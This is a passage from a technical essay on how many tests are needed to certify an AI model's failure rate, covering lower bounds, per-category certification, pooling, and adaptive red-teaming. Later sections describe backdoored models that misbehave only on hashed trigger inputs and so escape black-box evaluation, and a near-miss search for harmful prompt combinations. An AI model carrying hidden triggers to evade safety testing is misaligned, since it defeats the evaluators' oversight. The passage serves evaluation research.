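After n clean tests, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − α^(1/n), and no method that keeps its probability of error to at most α for every model can always report a lower limit. Suppose a method did. A model whose failure rate lay between the two limits would produce a clean record with probability above α, and the method's limit would be wrong each time. This is the two-model proof applied to the bound instead of the certificate.

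### Certifying a model that sometimes fails

So far the good model has had a failure rate of zero, which is the easiest case. Real models are rarely that good, and the zero-failure test often rejects them even when their failure rate is below the tolerance. At a tolerance of one in 1,000, a model must fail less than about once in 58,000 uses to have a 95% chance of passing.

Suppose the tester wants to give that same 95% chance to a model that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the tolerated rate. The two hypotheses are then failure rates of 1/2,000 and 1/1,000. Either model could fail during testing, so the earlier proof doesn't apply, and we use one based on the KL divergence instead.

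The decision to certify is itself an observation with two possible outcomes. It should come out as "yes" with probability 0.95 for the better model and 0.05 for the worse one. The evidence this decision carries in favour of the better model, when the better model is the true one, is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) = 2.65.

A decision can't contain more evidence than the test results behind it, and each test contributes only the KL divergence between the two rates, 0.0001536. Dividing 2.65 by that gives about 17,300 tests. If the tester may stop early, the same figure is a lower bound on the average number of tests. Proving this also requires Wald's identity, by which the average total evidence equals the average number of tests times the evidence per test. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses the identity to prove that the minimum is ln(1/α) divided by the divergence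 when the test always accepts a good model eventually. *On Optimal Quantization in Sequential Detection* (2021) states the version used here, Wald's bound for two given error probabilities.

The number of tests a bound requires depends heavily on how it measures distance. The second of those papers also gives a bound by Hoeffding that uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For one test of these two models the distance is 0.0005, and Hoeffding's bound requires only 1,800 tests. This bound is still useful when a KL divergence is infinite, as can happen with a model that never fails, because a single failure rules that model out.

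A tester who has to fix the number of tests in advance needs at least about 31,400, compared with 17,300, to keep both error probabilities at 5%. The best such rule certifies the model if it has few enough failures, in this case 22 or fewer. The number of tests and the failure limit come from calculating the binomial probabilities directly. A model at the tolerance would average 31 failures, and one at half the tolerance would average 16. The table repeats the calculation for other true rates, with the same tolerance of one in 1,000 and the same error probabilities.

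| True failure rate | KL lower bound on average number of tests | Fixed number of tests needed | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,650 | 2,995 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,950 | 6,290 | 2 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5,540 | 9,150 | 4 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 17,300 | 31,400 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,250 | 123,000 | 243,000 | 217 |

Every figure in the two middle columns is almost exactly inversely proportional to the tolerance. If a model's failure rate is half the tolerance, certifying it at a tolerance of one in 10,000 takes ten times as many tests as at one in 1,000, or about 314,000 when the number of tests is fixed in advance.

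A model whose failure rate lies between the two hypotheses can take even more tests on average. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates Hoeffding's lower bound for this case. The bound's leading term has the larger of the two KL divergences from the true rate to the hypotheses in its denominator. At a failure rate of about one in 1,390, both divergences equal 0.000043 per test, less than a third of the evidence per test in the previous example. Because the results at that rate favour neither hypothesis, a clear answer may take many tests.

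The number of clean tests needed also depends on which alternative the tester has in mind. A run of 2,995 clean tests is 20 times as likely from a flawless model as from one at the tolerance, but only 4.5 times as likely from a model that fails once in 2,000 uses as from one at the tolerance. Kaur calculates that raising the ratio of 4.5 to 10 takes 4,602 clean tests, and raising it to 100 takes 9,204. Kaur bases the required ratio on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should ask for a ratio of 100.

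### Absolute and relative precision

Some testers want an estimate of the failure rate instead of a certificate. The number of tests they need depends on whether they care about absolute error, such as 0.1 percentage points either way, or relative error, such as 10% of the rate.

Absolute precision is cheap when failures are rare. Thulin shows that the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has an expected width of about

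2z√(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The error is therefore of order √(p/n) + 1/n. With 10,000 tests, the interval is about 0.020 wide for a failure rate of one half and 0.0013 wide for a rate of one in 1,000. In absolute terms the rarer event gives an estimate fifteen times as precise. But 0.0013 is more than the whole of the rate being estimated, while 0.020 is only 4% of one half.

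The 1/n term dominates when the rate is far below 1/n. The sample will then usually contain no failures, and the tester learns little beyond an upper limit of a few times 1/n. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, does not take into account that the rate is small, so it would require about 1.5 million tests instead of 3,000 to conclude from a run with no failures that the rate is at most 0.001.

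Estimating a failure rate p with a standard error of ε times the rate takes about 1/(pε²) tests, the same rule as for rare sales. Huang and colleagues' two-distribution argument also applies to failure rates, so no estimation method avoids this growth in the number of tests as p or ε shrinks. At a rate of one in 1,000, a standard error of half the rate takes 4,000 tests, and a standard error of 1% of the rate takes ten million. At a rate of one in 100,000, both numbers are a hundred times larger.

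If the failure rate can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of tests guarantees an estimate with any given relative precision. A million tests would usually produce no failures whether the true rate was one in ten million or one in 100 million. A certificate avoids this problem because it would be the same for both rates.

### A packing set on one line

We can check whether using more than two hypotheses proves a higher lower bound on the number of samples. Failure rates lie on a line, so the natural packing set is a row of M candidate rates near some value p, spaced 2δ apart, where δ is the precision the tester wants.

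Fano's inequality again sets the evidence in the data, D, against ln M. For two nearby rates, the KL divergence per test is about the squared gap between them divided by 2p. Averaged over all pairs, including each candidate paired with itself, the evidence from n tests is

D ≈ nδ²(M² − 1)/(3p).

For a fixed M, the lower bound on the chance of picking the wrong candidate becomes small only when n is of order p/δ². With δ = εp, that is 1/(pε²), the same rate as with two hypotheses.

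The constants are worse. Suppose a tester wants to measure a rate of one in 1,000 to within 1%, and to succeed at least three times in four. The ordinary estimate, failures divided by tests, needs about 13 million tests. Each proof guarantees a smaller number:

| Candidate rates | Lower bound on tests |
|---|---|
| 2 (Le Cam) | 2,500,000 |
| 4 (Fano) | 690,000 |
| 10 (Fano) | 310,000 |
| 20 (Fano) | 120,000 |

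Fano's inequality gives its strongest result here with four candidates, and adding more weakens it. As the number of candidates M grows, the uncertainty grows only as ln M, while the average evidence for telling candidates apart grows as M², because most of the new pairs are far apart and easy to distinguish. Only neighbours are hard to tell apart, and two of them are enough to show the difficulty. In the pricing problem, each extra cell added an unknown that couldn't be estimated from the other cells' data, whereas here every test provides evidence about every candidate.

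Spacing the candidates by factors of two doesn't change this. A list that runs from one in 1,000 down to one in 1,024,000 gives a bound of hundreds of thousands of tests, but the two rarest rates, one in 512,000 and one in 1,024,000, are enough to prove a bound of that order.

Chen and colleagues describe a line of work, begun by Donoho and Liu in 1987, that uses the two-point method to find both upper and lower bounds for a large class of estimation problems. The central quantity is how much the value being estimated can differ between two distributions that are hard to tell apart from the data. The failure rate is a particularly simple case, since each test amounts to one toss of the same coin.

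A certificate is even simpler because it has only two possible answers. The correct answer is to refuse if the failure rate is above the tolerance and to approve if the rate is low enough to count as good. A hundred candidate rates on the same side would all share one correct answer, so they would not form a packing set for this decision.

The limit holds, but proving it doesn't require a packing set. The zero-failure test needs only 2,995 independent samples to certify a flawless model at one in 1,000 with a 5% false certification probability, so no set of hypotheses can be used to prove that a tester needs more for the same task.

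## Many failure rates at once: where packing sets raise the sample size

Certifying a model's average failure rate doesn't rule out a much higher rate in one kind of use. Suppose a model's traffic divides evenly among 20 categories, such as languages or subject areas, and the model fails once in 10,000 uses on average. It could fail once in 500 uses in one category and never in the other 19. To certify the 1-in-10,000 rate in every category, a developer needs about 599,000 tests without a failure, 20 times the 29,956 needed to certify the average.

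Language models treat groups of users differently. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) varied a question's language, its framing and the signs of how much the user knew about the subject. It found clear gaps between average and worst-group scores, and the user's apparent knowledge had the strongest and most consistent effect. The scores measure answer quality, not harm, but an average harm rate could hide the same kind of gap.

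### A tolerance for every category

Let the tester run n_k tests in category k, for each of K categories. Model A is flawless. There are also K faulty models, and model B_k fails at a rate just above the tolerance p0 in category k but never fails elsewhere. Only the tests in category k can tell B_k from A, so the two-model proof for a single rate applies to those tests alone:

(1 − β)(1 − p0)^(n_k) ≤ α, for every k.

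With a tolerance of one in 10,000 and both error probabilities at 5%, each of 20 categories needs at least 29,443 tests, or 588,860 in total. Running the zero-failure test in every category takes 599,120.

This proof needs no packing set either, because the correct answer is to refuse all K faulty models. It is a series of two-model comparisons that all include model A. The total sample size grows because a test in one category provides no evidence about the others.

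The total is about the same if the tester draws from the deployment distribution instead of fixing a number for each category. A category with 5% of the traffic and a failure rate of one in 10,000 produces one failure per 200,000 uses overall, and ruling that out takes about 599,000 draws without a failure. A category with 1% of the traffic would take about three million. Testing that category directly still takes 29,956 draws, provided the tester can find inputs that represent how people use the model in that category.

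Moving tests between categories during testing does not remove the sum, as Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) prove in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*. One of their examples is a manufacturer who wants to certify that each machine in a batch works with at least a guaranteed probability. In the terms used here, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a wrong decision either way, the average number of tests for a model within the tolerance is at least

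2.65 × Σ_k 1 / KL(p_k‖p0),

where p_k is the true failure rate in category k and KL(p_k‖p0) is the evidence from one test. Categories close to the tolerance dominate the sum. If 19 categories are flawless and one fails at half the tolerance, the bound is about 676,000 tests, and that one category accounts for 173,000 of them. Showing that a model breaches the tolerance can take far fewer, because evidence about one bad category is enough.

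The number of categories grows quickly when testers define them by combinations of attributes. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 groups. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) study how to test whether a model's error rate in any group differs from the average by at least ε. For G groups of equal size and independent samples, they prove that every test needs on the order of G/ε² samples, and their proof also compares just two distributions.

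They then consider a weaker claim about the average gap across the worst-treated share of the population. For a fixed ε and a fixed share, the number of samples needed grows only as the square root of G. But this average can hide one badly treated group. If one of 1,024 equal groups has a gap of 0.5 and the rest have almost none, the average gap over the worst quarter is about 0.002.

A tester can make the same compromise with failure rates. If any quarter of all use had an average failure rate above one in 10,000, the overall rate would exceed one in 40,000. About 120,000 tests without a failure rule that out, however many categories there are. The table compares the possible claims for a flawless model with 20 equal categories, a tolerance of one in 10,000 and a false certification probability of 5%.

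| Claim | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| The average over all use is below the tolerance | 29,956 |
| The average over any quarter of use is below it | 120,000 |
| Every category is below it | 599,000 |
| A separate certificate for each category, with at most a 5% chance that any is false | 1,198,000 |

### When a further logarithm appears

The last row is twice the one above it because of a correction for making many claims. The single claim that every category is below the tolerance does not need that correction. Berger (1980) proves this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, using the example of upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards, such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property with a 5% error probability and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Fabric that does not meet the flammability standard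 can be accepted only if it passes the flammability test, so the buyer accepts it at most 5% of the time. The worst case is a fabric that just misses one standard and easily meets the rest.

Certifying each category separately takes more tests per category than a single claim, because each certificate can be false on its own. Suppose all 20 categories are just over the tolerance and each gets 29,956 tests. Each category has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance of issuing at least one false certificate is 64%. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 20 categories. Each category then needs ln(20/0.05)/p0, or about 59,900 tests, instead of ln(1/0.05)/p0. For K categories, the correction adds ln K to the numerator, so 1,000 categories would each need 3.3 times as many tests as a single claim.

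A tester could avoid the correction by withholding every certificate if any category fails, but one bad category would then block 19 good ones. Suppose instead that a flawless category must get its certificate 95% of the time, however bad the others are. When all 20 categories have failure rates just over the tolerance, any of them may show no failures by chance, and the tester must usually certify one that does. With equal numbers of tests, each category therefore needs at least about 58,800, so the correction adds very few unnecessary tests.

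The lower bound for finding out which category is bad does require a packing set. Suppose one of K categories fails once in 10,000 uses and the others once in 20,000. This gives K hypotheses, one for each category that could be the bad one. By Fano's inequality, naming the right category 95% of the time takes at least 65,000 tests in each category when K is 20, and 170,000 when K is 1,000. The bound grows with the logarithm of K because each good category has its own chance of looking bad. If the good categories never failed, a single failure would identify the bad one, and the logarithm would disappear.

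Requiring a model to pass every test also makes it hard for good models to get a certificate. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, warn that such combined tests have the correct error probability but often have poor power, so they reject many acceptable products. A model that fails once in 200,000 uses in every category is 20 times as good as it needs to be, yet it passes all of 20 zero-failure tests of 29,956 samples each only 5% of the time.

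Allowing some failures makes good models more likely to pass, but it requires many more tests. With 314,000 tests per category, a model whose failure rate is half the tolerance in every category has a 95% chance of passing each one but only a 36% chance of passing all 20. Raising the overall chance to 95% takes about 566,000 tests per category, or 11 million in total. The number of tests needed per category therefore depends on the number of categories if good models are to pass reliably.

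Saikali and Berger construct tests that accept more good products without raising the risk of accepting a bad one, but these tests can reject a product with better evidence than one they accept. The tests use p-values, and a p-value here is the chance that a product exactly at the standard would produce a result at least this good. For two standards, one of the tests accepts a product if both p-values are below 5% or both are between 5% and 10%. A product with p-values of 7% and 7% would pass while one with 7% and 4% would fail, which a regulator would find hard to defend.

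Developers who report only the worst category also tend to overstate its failure rate, because the worst observed result is partly bad luck. Suppose each of 20 categories has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and gets 10,000 tests. There is an 81% chance that at least one category shows three or more failures, so the worst observed rate will usually be at least three times the true rate. On a retest, that category will probably look better even if the model hasn't changed.

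*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found this problem in attempts to raise a model's worst-group score by choosing a better prompt. On a collection of online comments, the apparent gain was within the range of chance. On a multilingual set of toxic text, the lowest-scoring group changed, which hid a real improvement on Amharic. The paper recommends also reporting the gain for the group that was worst at the start and the gain that selection alone would produce.

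### A failure rate that varies with context

A failure rate may also change gradually rather than at sharp category boundaries, for example as requests become more technical or conversations get longer. Suppose each input has a context score between 0 and 1, and real use is spread evenly over that range. Suppose also that the failure rate changes by at most L per unit of score, so if two scores differ by 0.1, their failure rates differ by at most 0.1L. The tester wants to estimate the failure rate at every score.

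The packing set that Xie and colleagues built for prices can be adapted to this problem. They do not state the resulting bound for failure rates, so we give the steps and conditions in full.

1. Start with a model whose failure rate is p at every score. Cut the range of scores into m cells of width h = 1/m. In each cell, either leave the rate alone or raise it slightly in the first half and lower it equally in the second. The limit L allows a change of up to Lh/4. The average stays exactly p, so no test of the average can detect the pattern.
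2. As in the pricing proof, keep only the patterns that the Gilbert–Varshamov bound supplies, any two of which differ in at least a fixed share of the cells. The root-mean-square distance between their failure-rate maps is then at least of order Lh.
3. Where two patterns differ, the KL divergence between their outcomes is at most of order (Lh)²/p per test. For all n tests together it is at most of order nL²h²/p.
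4. The logarithm of the number of patterns is again of order m, which is 1/h. By Fano's inequality, the tester cannot reliably identify the pattern while nL²h²/p is much smaller than 1/h. The two are equal when h = (p/(nL²))^(1/3).
5. The typical error of the map, Lh, is therefore at least of order **(Lp/n)^(1/3)**.

To detect changes as large as p, the tester needs this error to be at most p, which takes on the order of L/p² tests. The rate can change by p within a stretch of width p/L, so the range contains L/p stretches that behave like separate categories, and each needs about 1/p tests. Estimating the average to within a similar margin takes only on the order of 1/p tests.

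The next table uses L = 0.01, so the failure rates at the two ends of the range differ by at most one percentage point. It sets the unknown constants to one.

| Failure rate p | Tests for the average, order 1/p | Tests for the map, order L/p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

If the failure rate is ten times smaller, the map takes a hundred times as many tests, because there are ten times as many stretches and each one needs ten times as many tests.

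The derivation assumes passive sampling and a limit L at least several times larger than p. If L were smaller than p, the rate would vary so little that the average would describe every context fairly well. The number of tests n must also be at least of order L/p², or the changes in step 1 would push some failure rates below zero. With fewer tests, a different construction gives an error of order √(L/n), which is larger than p.

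Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2015), in *Minimax theory for a class of non-linear statistical inverse problems*, find the same two ranges in a model that approximates pass-or-fail data. For fixed L, the error at a single context is of order (p/n)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, and of order n^(−1/2) once p falls below about n^(−1/2). Because these results are for an approximating model, they support the derivation but do not replace it.

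As with prices, the packing set is needed because the error is averaged over the whole range. Either Fano's inequality or Assouad's method, which Chen and colleagues describe, can prove the bound. Assouad's method arranges the hypotheses as the corners of a hypercube, which fits this construction because each cell has one yes-or-no choice. With either method, the extra tests are needed because there are many separate unknowns.

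Certifying that the failure rate is below the tolerance at every score is again a single claim, so it needs only two hypotheses. The hardest bad model to catch has a failure rate that starts just above p0 at one end of the range and falls to zero as fast as L allows. Its average failure rate is p0²/(2L). With a tolerance of one in 10,000 and L = 0.01, that average is one in two million, and ruling it out takes about six million clean tests, 200 times as many as certifying the average at the same tolerance. Six million tests are also enough, because any smooth map that exceeds the tolerance somewhere has at least that average.

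A map over several scores takes many more tests to learn. With d scores, such as length, technicality and the apparent age of the user, the tester has about (L/p)^d regions to examine and needs on the order of (1/p)(L/p)^d tests. For a failure rate of one in 1,000 and L = 0.01, that is 10,000 tests with one score, 100,000 with two and 100 million with five.

For a fixed p and L, the error of the map falls only as n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving it takes eight times as many tests with one score (d = 1) and 128 times as many with five. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) applies a theorem that Stone proved in 1982 to pass-or-fail outcomes and obtains the same rate, stated for the squared error. The paper also gives a matching upper bound and notes that a similar limit holds even when the tester chooses the inputs. Pricing has one more dimension, because the seller must also learn how valuations are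 distributed near the best price. Xie and colleagues conjecture that the revenue loss with d characteristics is of order n^(−2/(3+d)).

### Pooling results across categories

These totals assume that any category could be bad while the others are good. A tester who can rule that out needs fewer tests. The simplest assumption caps how much worse than average a category can be. If no category's failure rate is more than three times the average, certifying the average at one in 30,000 also certifies every category at one in 10,000. That takes about 90,000 clean tests instead of 599,000. With 20 equal categories, no category's rate can exceed 20 times the average, so a cap of 20 rules nothing out and the total is again 599,000.

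Hierarchical models make the weaker assumption that the failure rates of related categories come from a common distribution. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) divides a model's tasks into domains and subdomains and counts the correct answers in each. Estimates for subdomains with few results draw on evidence from others in the same domain, while estimates for those with many results depend mainly on their own. The method combines the domains' rates, weighted by how often people use each domain, but does not share evidence between domains. The weights can also be uncertain.

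*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies the same idea to individual prompts. It describes partial pooling as a compromise between treating all prompts as equally difficult and analysing each one alone. It argues that this gives more stable estimates, particularly when some prompts have far more results than others.

Stable estimates can still be wrong about an unusual category. Suppose a hierarchical model uses results from other categories to set a prior failure rate of around one in 100,000, with as much weight as 100,000 tests. A new category passes 300 tests without a failure. The 300 tests alone support a 95% upper limit of about one in 100, but the pooled limit is about one in 33,000. If the category's true failure rate is one in 1,000, it will pass all 300 tests 74% of the time, and the tester will certify its failure rate as below one in 10,000.

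The lower bound for separate categories covers models that are bad in one category and flawless elsewhere, to which the hierarchical model assigns almost no probability. How rare such models are depends on what causes the failures. A general weakness in refusing harmful requests may affect every language to a similar degree, but a filter that does not work in one language would make the failure rate much higher in that language than in the rest.

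Data from other categories can only partly test the assumption. Suppose a tester randomly samples 20 categories from a larger population and knows for certain that all 20 are within the tolerance. The 95% upper limit on the share of bad categories in that population is still 14%, by the same calculation as for 20 patients without a complication. More tests within the same 20 categories would not lower this limit.

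Resampling existing data has a similar limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies methods that let a model decline to answer in order to keep its error rate at or below 10%, and reports results for both the average and the worst group. When a method never exceeded 10% in 500 random splits of the data, the paper used the rule of three to report a violation rate of up to 0.6% rather than zero. Because all 500 splits reuse the same pool of examples, the 0.6% reflects only variation between splits and can't account for a group missing from the pool.

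## When red-teamers choose their prompts as they go

Red-teamers who choose each prompt in light of earlier answers usually find failures faster than random sampling does. But in the worst case, they need as many tests as random sampling to certify a low failure rate. If failures could lie anywhere among the possible inputs, certifying a rate of one in 1,000 still takes at least 2,943 tests. Choosing prompts this way reduces that number only when the tester knows something about where failures lie, and the certificate is then only as reliable as that knowledge.

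### Evidence from an adaptive test

The lower bounds for passive sampling multiply the evidence from one test by the number of tests, because every test is a draw from the same distribution. In adaptive testing, each prompt depends on earlier answers, so two models soon face different prompts. A model that fails on a role-play request will get more role-play requests, while one that passes may get questions about chemistry. The total evidence depends on the red team's method as well as on the models, so there is no fixed amount per test to multiply.

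The solution is to count the evidence prompt by prompt. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of the red team's choices and of the model's answers. After the same conversation, the red team would choose its next prompt in the same way whichever model it faced. If we divide the transcript's probability under model A by its probability under model B, the factors for the red team's choices therefore cancel. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) uses this cancellation to prove a lower bound for certifying reliability with adaptively chosen queries. Only the answers contribute, and averaging the logarithm of the ratio gives

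KL(transcript under A ‖ transcript under B) = Σ_x E_A[N_x] · KL(A_x‖B_x).

Here N_x is the number of times the red team asks prompt x, E_A[N_x] is the average of N_x over runs against model A, and KL(A_x‖B_x) is the average evidence that one of A's answers to x gives for A over B.

In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier turned this into a general lower bound for bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payoffs. For a red team, each prompt is a machine and each answer is a payoff. By their lemma, the sum must be at least as large as the evidence in any yes-or-no decision based on the transcript, even if the tester decides along the way when to stop. To certify model A with probability 95% and model B with probability 5%, a tester needs a sum of at least 2.65, the same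 as for passive sampling. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) credits Combes and Proutière with independently introducing this form of the argument, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the approach back to Chernoff in 1959.

The formula also shows how choosing prompts can help. Suppose two models differ only on role-play requests, which make up 5% of real use. Model A fails on 1% of them and model B on 2%. One role-play prompt then provides evidence of 0.0031, and any other prompt provides none. A tester who draws from real use needs at least 17,000 tests on average to tell the models apart, while one who sends only role-play requests may need as few as 850. Any method needs at least 2.65 divided by the evidence from the most informative prompt. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* assumes a limit on the information in each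 query because a single query might otherwise settle the question.

### Packing sets for adaptive testers

The red team in that example knew where the two models differed. Suppose instead that one of 20 kinds of prompt has a failure rate of 2%, the other 19 have a rate of 1%, and the red team has to identify the one with the higher rate. There are then 20 possible models, one for each kind of prompt that could have the higher rate. Fano's inequality is the natural tool for this problem, but its usual form uses the distance between each model's distribution of transcripts and the average over all 20. That average is hard to calculate in an adaptive test because it depends on everything the red team might do against every model.

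Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with what they call the interactive Fano method. It compares the real transcripts with a reference distribution, Q, which the author of the proof may choose freely. Transcripts drawn from Q are "ghost data", because they carry no information about the true model. Let ρ be the probability that the red team would still give an acceptable answer after seeing ghost data, by luck alone. If

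average over models M of D(transcript under M, Q) < D(coin with success rate 1 − δ, coin with success rate ρ),

then the red team gives an unacceptable answer with probability at least δ. The distance D can be the KL divergence in either direction, the total variation distance or any other member of a wide family.

The reference is a model that fails on 1% of prompts of each of the 20 kinds. Its transcripts contain no information about which kind is bad in the real model, so the red team names the right one with probability 1/20. Averaged over the 20 possibilities, the red team uses only a twentieth of its n prompts on the bad kind, so the average evidence, measured from the reference to the real models, is 0.0031n/20. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 95% requires average evidence of at least 2.65, so the red team needs at least 17,000 prompts, or 20 times 850. This interactive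 bound is stronger than the ordinary form of Fano's inequality, which covers fewer methods and gives a lower bound of only about 6,400 prompts for a tester who divides passive tests equally among the kinds.

The classical methods are special cases. Using two models and the total variation distance gives Le Cam's method, taking the average transcript as the reference gives Fano's, and comparing one random mixture of models with another gives Assouad's.

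As with passive sampling, packing sets matter when there are many separate unknowns. In a linear bandit, the expected payoff of each choice is a weighted sum of d features with unknown weights. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier lower bound, which extends the two-point idea to adaptive data, shows only that finding a choice within ε of the best takes at least order d/ε² rounds. It actually takes order d²/ε² rounds, which researchers usually prove with Fano's or Assouad's method. With 100 unknown weights, the two-point bound is too low by a factor of about 100.

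Two hypotheses are again enough to prove a lower bound for certifying one overall failure rate. But if the bad hypothesis were a single faulty model, a red team that knew which prompts it fails on could use them immediately. The bad hypothesis therefore has to be a random mixture of models that fail on different prompts.

### Failures that nobody can guess

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, builds such a mixture. Each faulty model misbehaves only on a hidden set of trigger inputs, which make up a random fraction ε of all inputs, and behaves exactly like a safe model on the rest. A hash function determines which inputs are triggers and scatters them so that the result for one prompt gives no information about any other, even one that differs by a single letter.

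The loss gap, L, is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and the rest. If the safe model never fails and the faulty one always fails on triggers, L is 1 and the faulty model's failure rate is ε. For any red team that asks m prompts, however it chooses them, the expected error in its estimate of average harm is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

on some model in the class. We can prove this by running one red team against both models.

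1. Run the red team against the safe model and keep a list of its m prompts.
2. Only now draw the trigger set. The safe model's answers did not depend on it, so each prompt on the list is a trigger with probability ε. The chance that the list contains any trigger is at most mε.
3. If it contains none, run the red team again, this time against the faulty model, with the same random choices. The first prompt is the same and gets the same answer, so the second prompt is also the same, and so on to the end. The red team reports the same estimate for both models.
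4. The true averages differ by εL, so the errors on the two models add up to at least εL. The average error is at least half of that, with probability at least 1 − mε. Srivastava's version of this step is looser by a factor of two, which gives the 4 in the formula.

The argument assumes that real use covers so many different inputs that the m prompts make up a negligible share of it.

The bound falls to zero at m = 1/ε only because step 2 adds the probabilities for the separate prompts. With this hash function, the results for different prompts are independent, so m different prompts all miss the trigger set with probability (1 − ε)^m. The next table compares Srivastava's bound with this direct calculation for a failure rate of one in 1,000 and L = 1. Errors are in failures per 100,000 uses, where the true rate is 100.

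| Prompts asked | Chance of missing every failure | Srivastava's bound on the error | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 22.5 | 45 |
| 500 | 61% | 12.5 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0 | 18 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0 | 2.5 |

The same argument applies to certification. If the red team certifies the safe model with probability at least 1 − β, it certifies the faulty one with probability at least (1 − β)(1 − ε)^m. The two-model proof for passive sampling uses the same inequality, so the minimum is again 2,943 tests for a tolerance of one in 1,000. A passive tester needs only 2,995, so adaptation can barely reduce the number of tests for failures like these. Its only advantage is a small one: the tester can avoid repeating prompts, which matters only if there are few enough inputs to test a large share of them.

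Srivastava proves that a tester who samples passively from a test distribution has a worst-case error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where δ is the share of trigger inputs in real use and ε is their share in the tests. If triggers make up one in 1,000 tests but one in ten real uses, the worst-case error after 160 tests is still at least 2.1 percentage points. Here δ is larger than ε because the tests don't match deployment. The adaptive bound has no separate δ, because a trigger set scattered at random makes up the same average share, ε, of any distribution.

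Srivastava notes that these are worst-case constructions and that ordinary trained models may not behave this way. A backdoor that responds only to a secret password comes close to the worst case, but failures usually have some pattern that a red team can learn.

### Why a clean run leaves nothing to adapt to

There is a simpler reason why adaptation cannot help certify a flawless model. If the red team sees only "pass" or "fail", it will see "pass" after every prompt. Its choice of each prompt can depend only on those earlier results, so it could have written the whole list before the first test. If the team also makes random choices, it could have made those in advance too.

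When a model passes every test, the evidence therefore comes from a fixed list of prompts. Adaptation changes the list only after a failure, and by then the model has already failed the zero-failure test. To certify a flawless model with fewer tests, the tester has to put better prompts on the list or learn more from each answer than whether it passed.

### When chosen prompts replace thousands of tests

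Suppose that every request has a known severity score, and that a model which fails on one request also fails on every more severe one. The tester sends one request with a severity score that only one in 1,000 real requests exceeds. If the model passes, it can fail only on more severe requests, so its failure rate is at most one in 1,000. This single test replaces the 2,995 that would otherwise be needed.

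If the model fails, adaptation becomes useful. The tester can try a request halfway down the scale, then move up or down according to the result. With 1,024 levels of severity, about ten tests find the level at which failures begin. If the tester also knows how common each level is in real use, they can calculate the failure rate. Random sampling would need about 100,000 tests to measure a rate near one in 1,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate.

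The tester needs more tests if models fail only some of the time. If the tester can assume only that every model with a failure rate above the tolerance fails on at least 10% of extreme requests, certifying a model takes 29 tests on extreme requests without a failure.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) finds a similar advantage in identifying a computer program from its outputs. With random inputs, the number of outputs to check grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error rate. An adaptive method starts with probabilities that a language model assigns to possible programs, and the number of queries it needs depends only on the probability initially assigned to the right program. If that probability is one in 2,000 and each query provides at least one bit of information, ten queries are enough for any ε. The method still needs as large a pool of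 inputs as random testing, but needs the correct output for only a few of them.

This would not help against Srivastava's hidden triggers. There are so many possible trigger sets that no prior could give each of them more than a tiny probability, so the number of queries needed would be enormous.

The severity assumption can also be wrong. Developers train models to refuse blatantly harmful requests, so a model might pass the most extreme test and still fail on milder or disguised versions. Running only the extreme test would then certify the model every time despite those failures.

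Answers that reveal near misses can reduce the number of tests needed in a similar way. Suppose a harmful output requires the right choice on five features of the prompt, such as its language, persona and format. Each feature has ten options, and only one of the 100,000 combinations works. If the red team sees only pass or fail, it needs about 50,000 attempts on average. If each answer shows how many features are right, the team can work on one feature at a time and finish in fewer than 50 attempts.

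Near misses can also help with certification. If the options for each feature are numbered from one to ten, a red-teamer can send one prompt with every feature set to option one, another with every feature set to option two, and so on. If a harmful combination exists, at least one of these ten prompts gets at least one feature right, so ten answers without a near miss rule it out. But this works only if every faulty model produces near misses. A model whose answers stayed entirely normal until all five features were right would almost certainly pass the ten tests.

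*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reports a similar limit on testing a system's parts. If a system fails only when all its components fail, and those failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components has no advantage over testing the whole system.

### Sellers who see only whether a buyer accepts

Pricing research measures how much a tester loses by seeing only yes-or-no answers, even when the tester can choose the questions freely. In the earlier pricing results, the seller sees customers' full valuations. A seller may instead see only whether each customer buys, but can then choose the next price based on earlier sales. *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares these two sources of information for a seller who wants at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible revenue.

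The table gives their rates for ε = 1%, with constants set to one. The monotone-hazard-rate and regular distributions are the two classes from the earlier pricing results, and the "quasi" classes relax their conditions.

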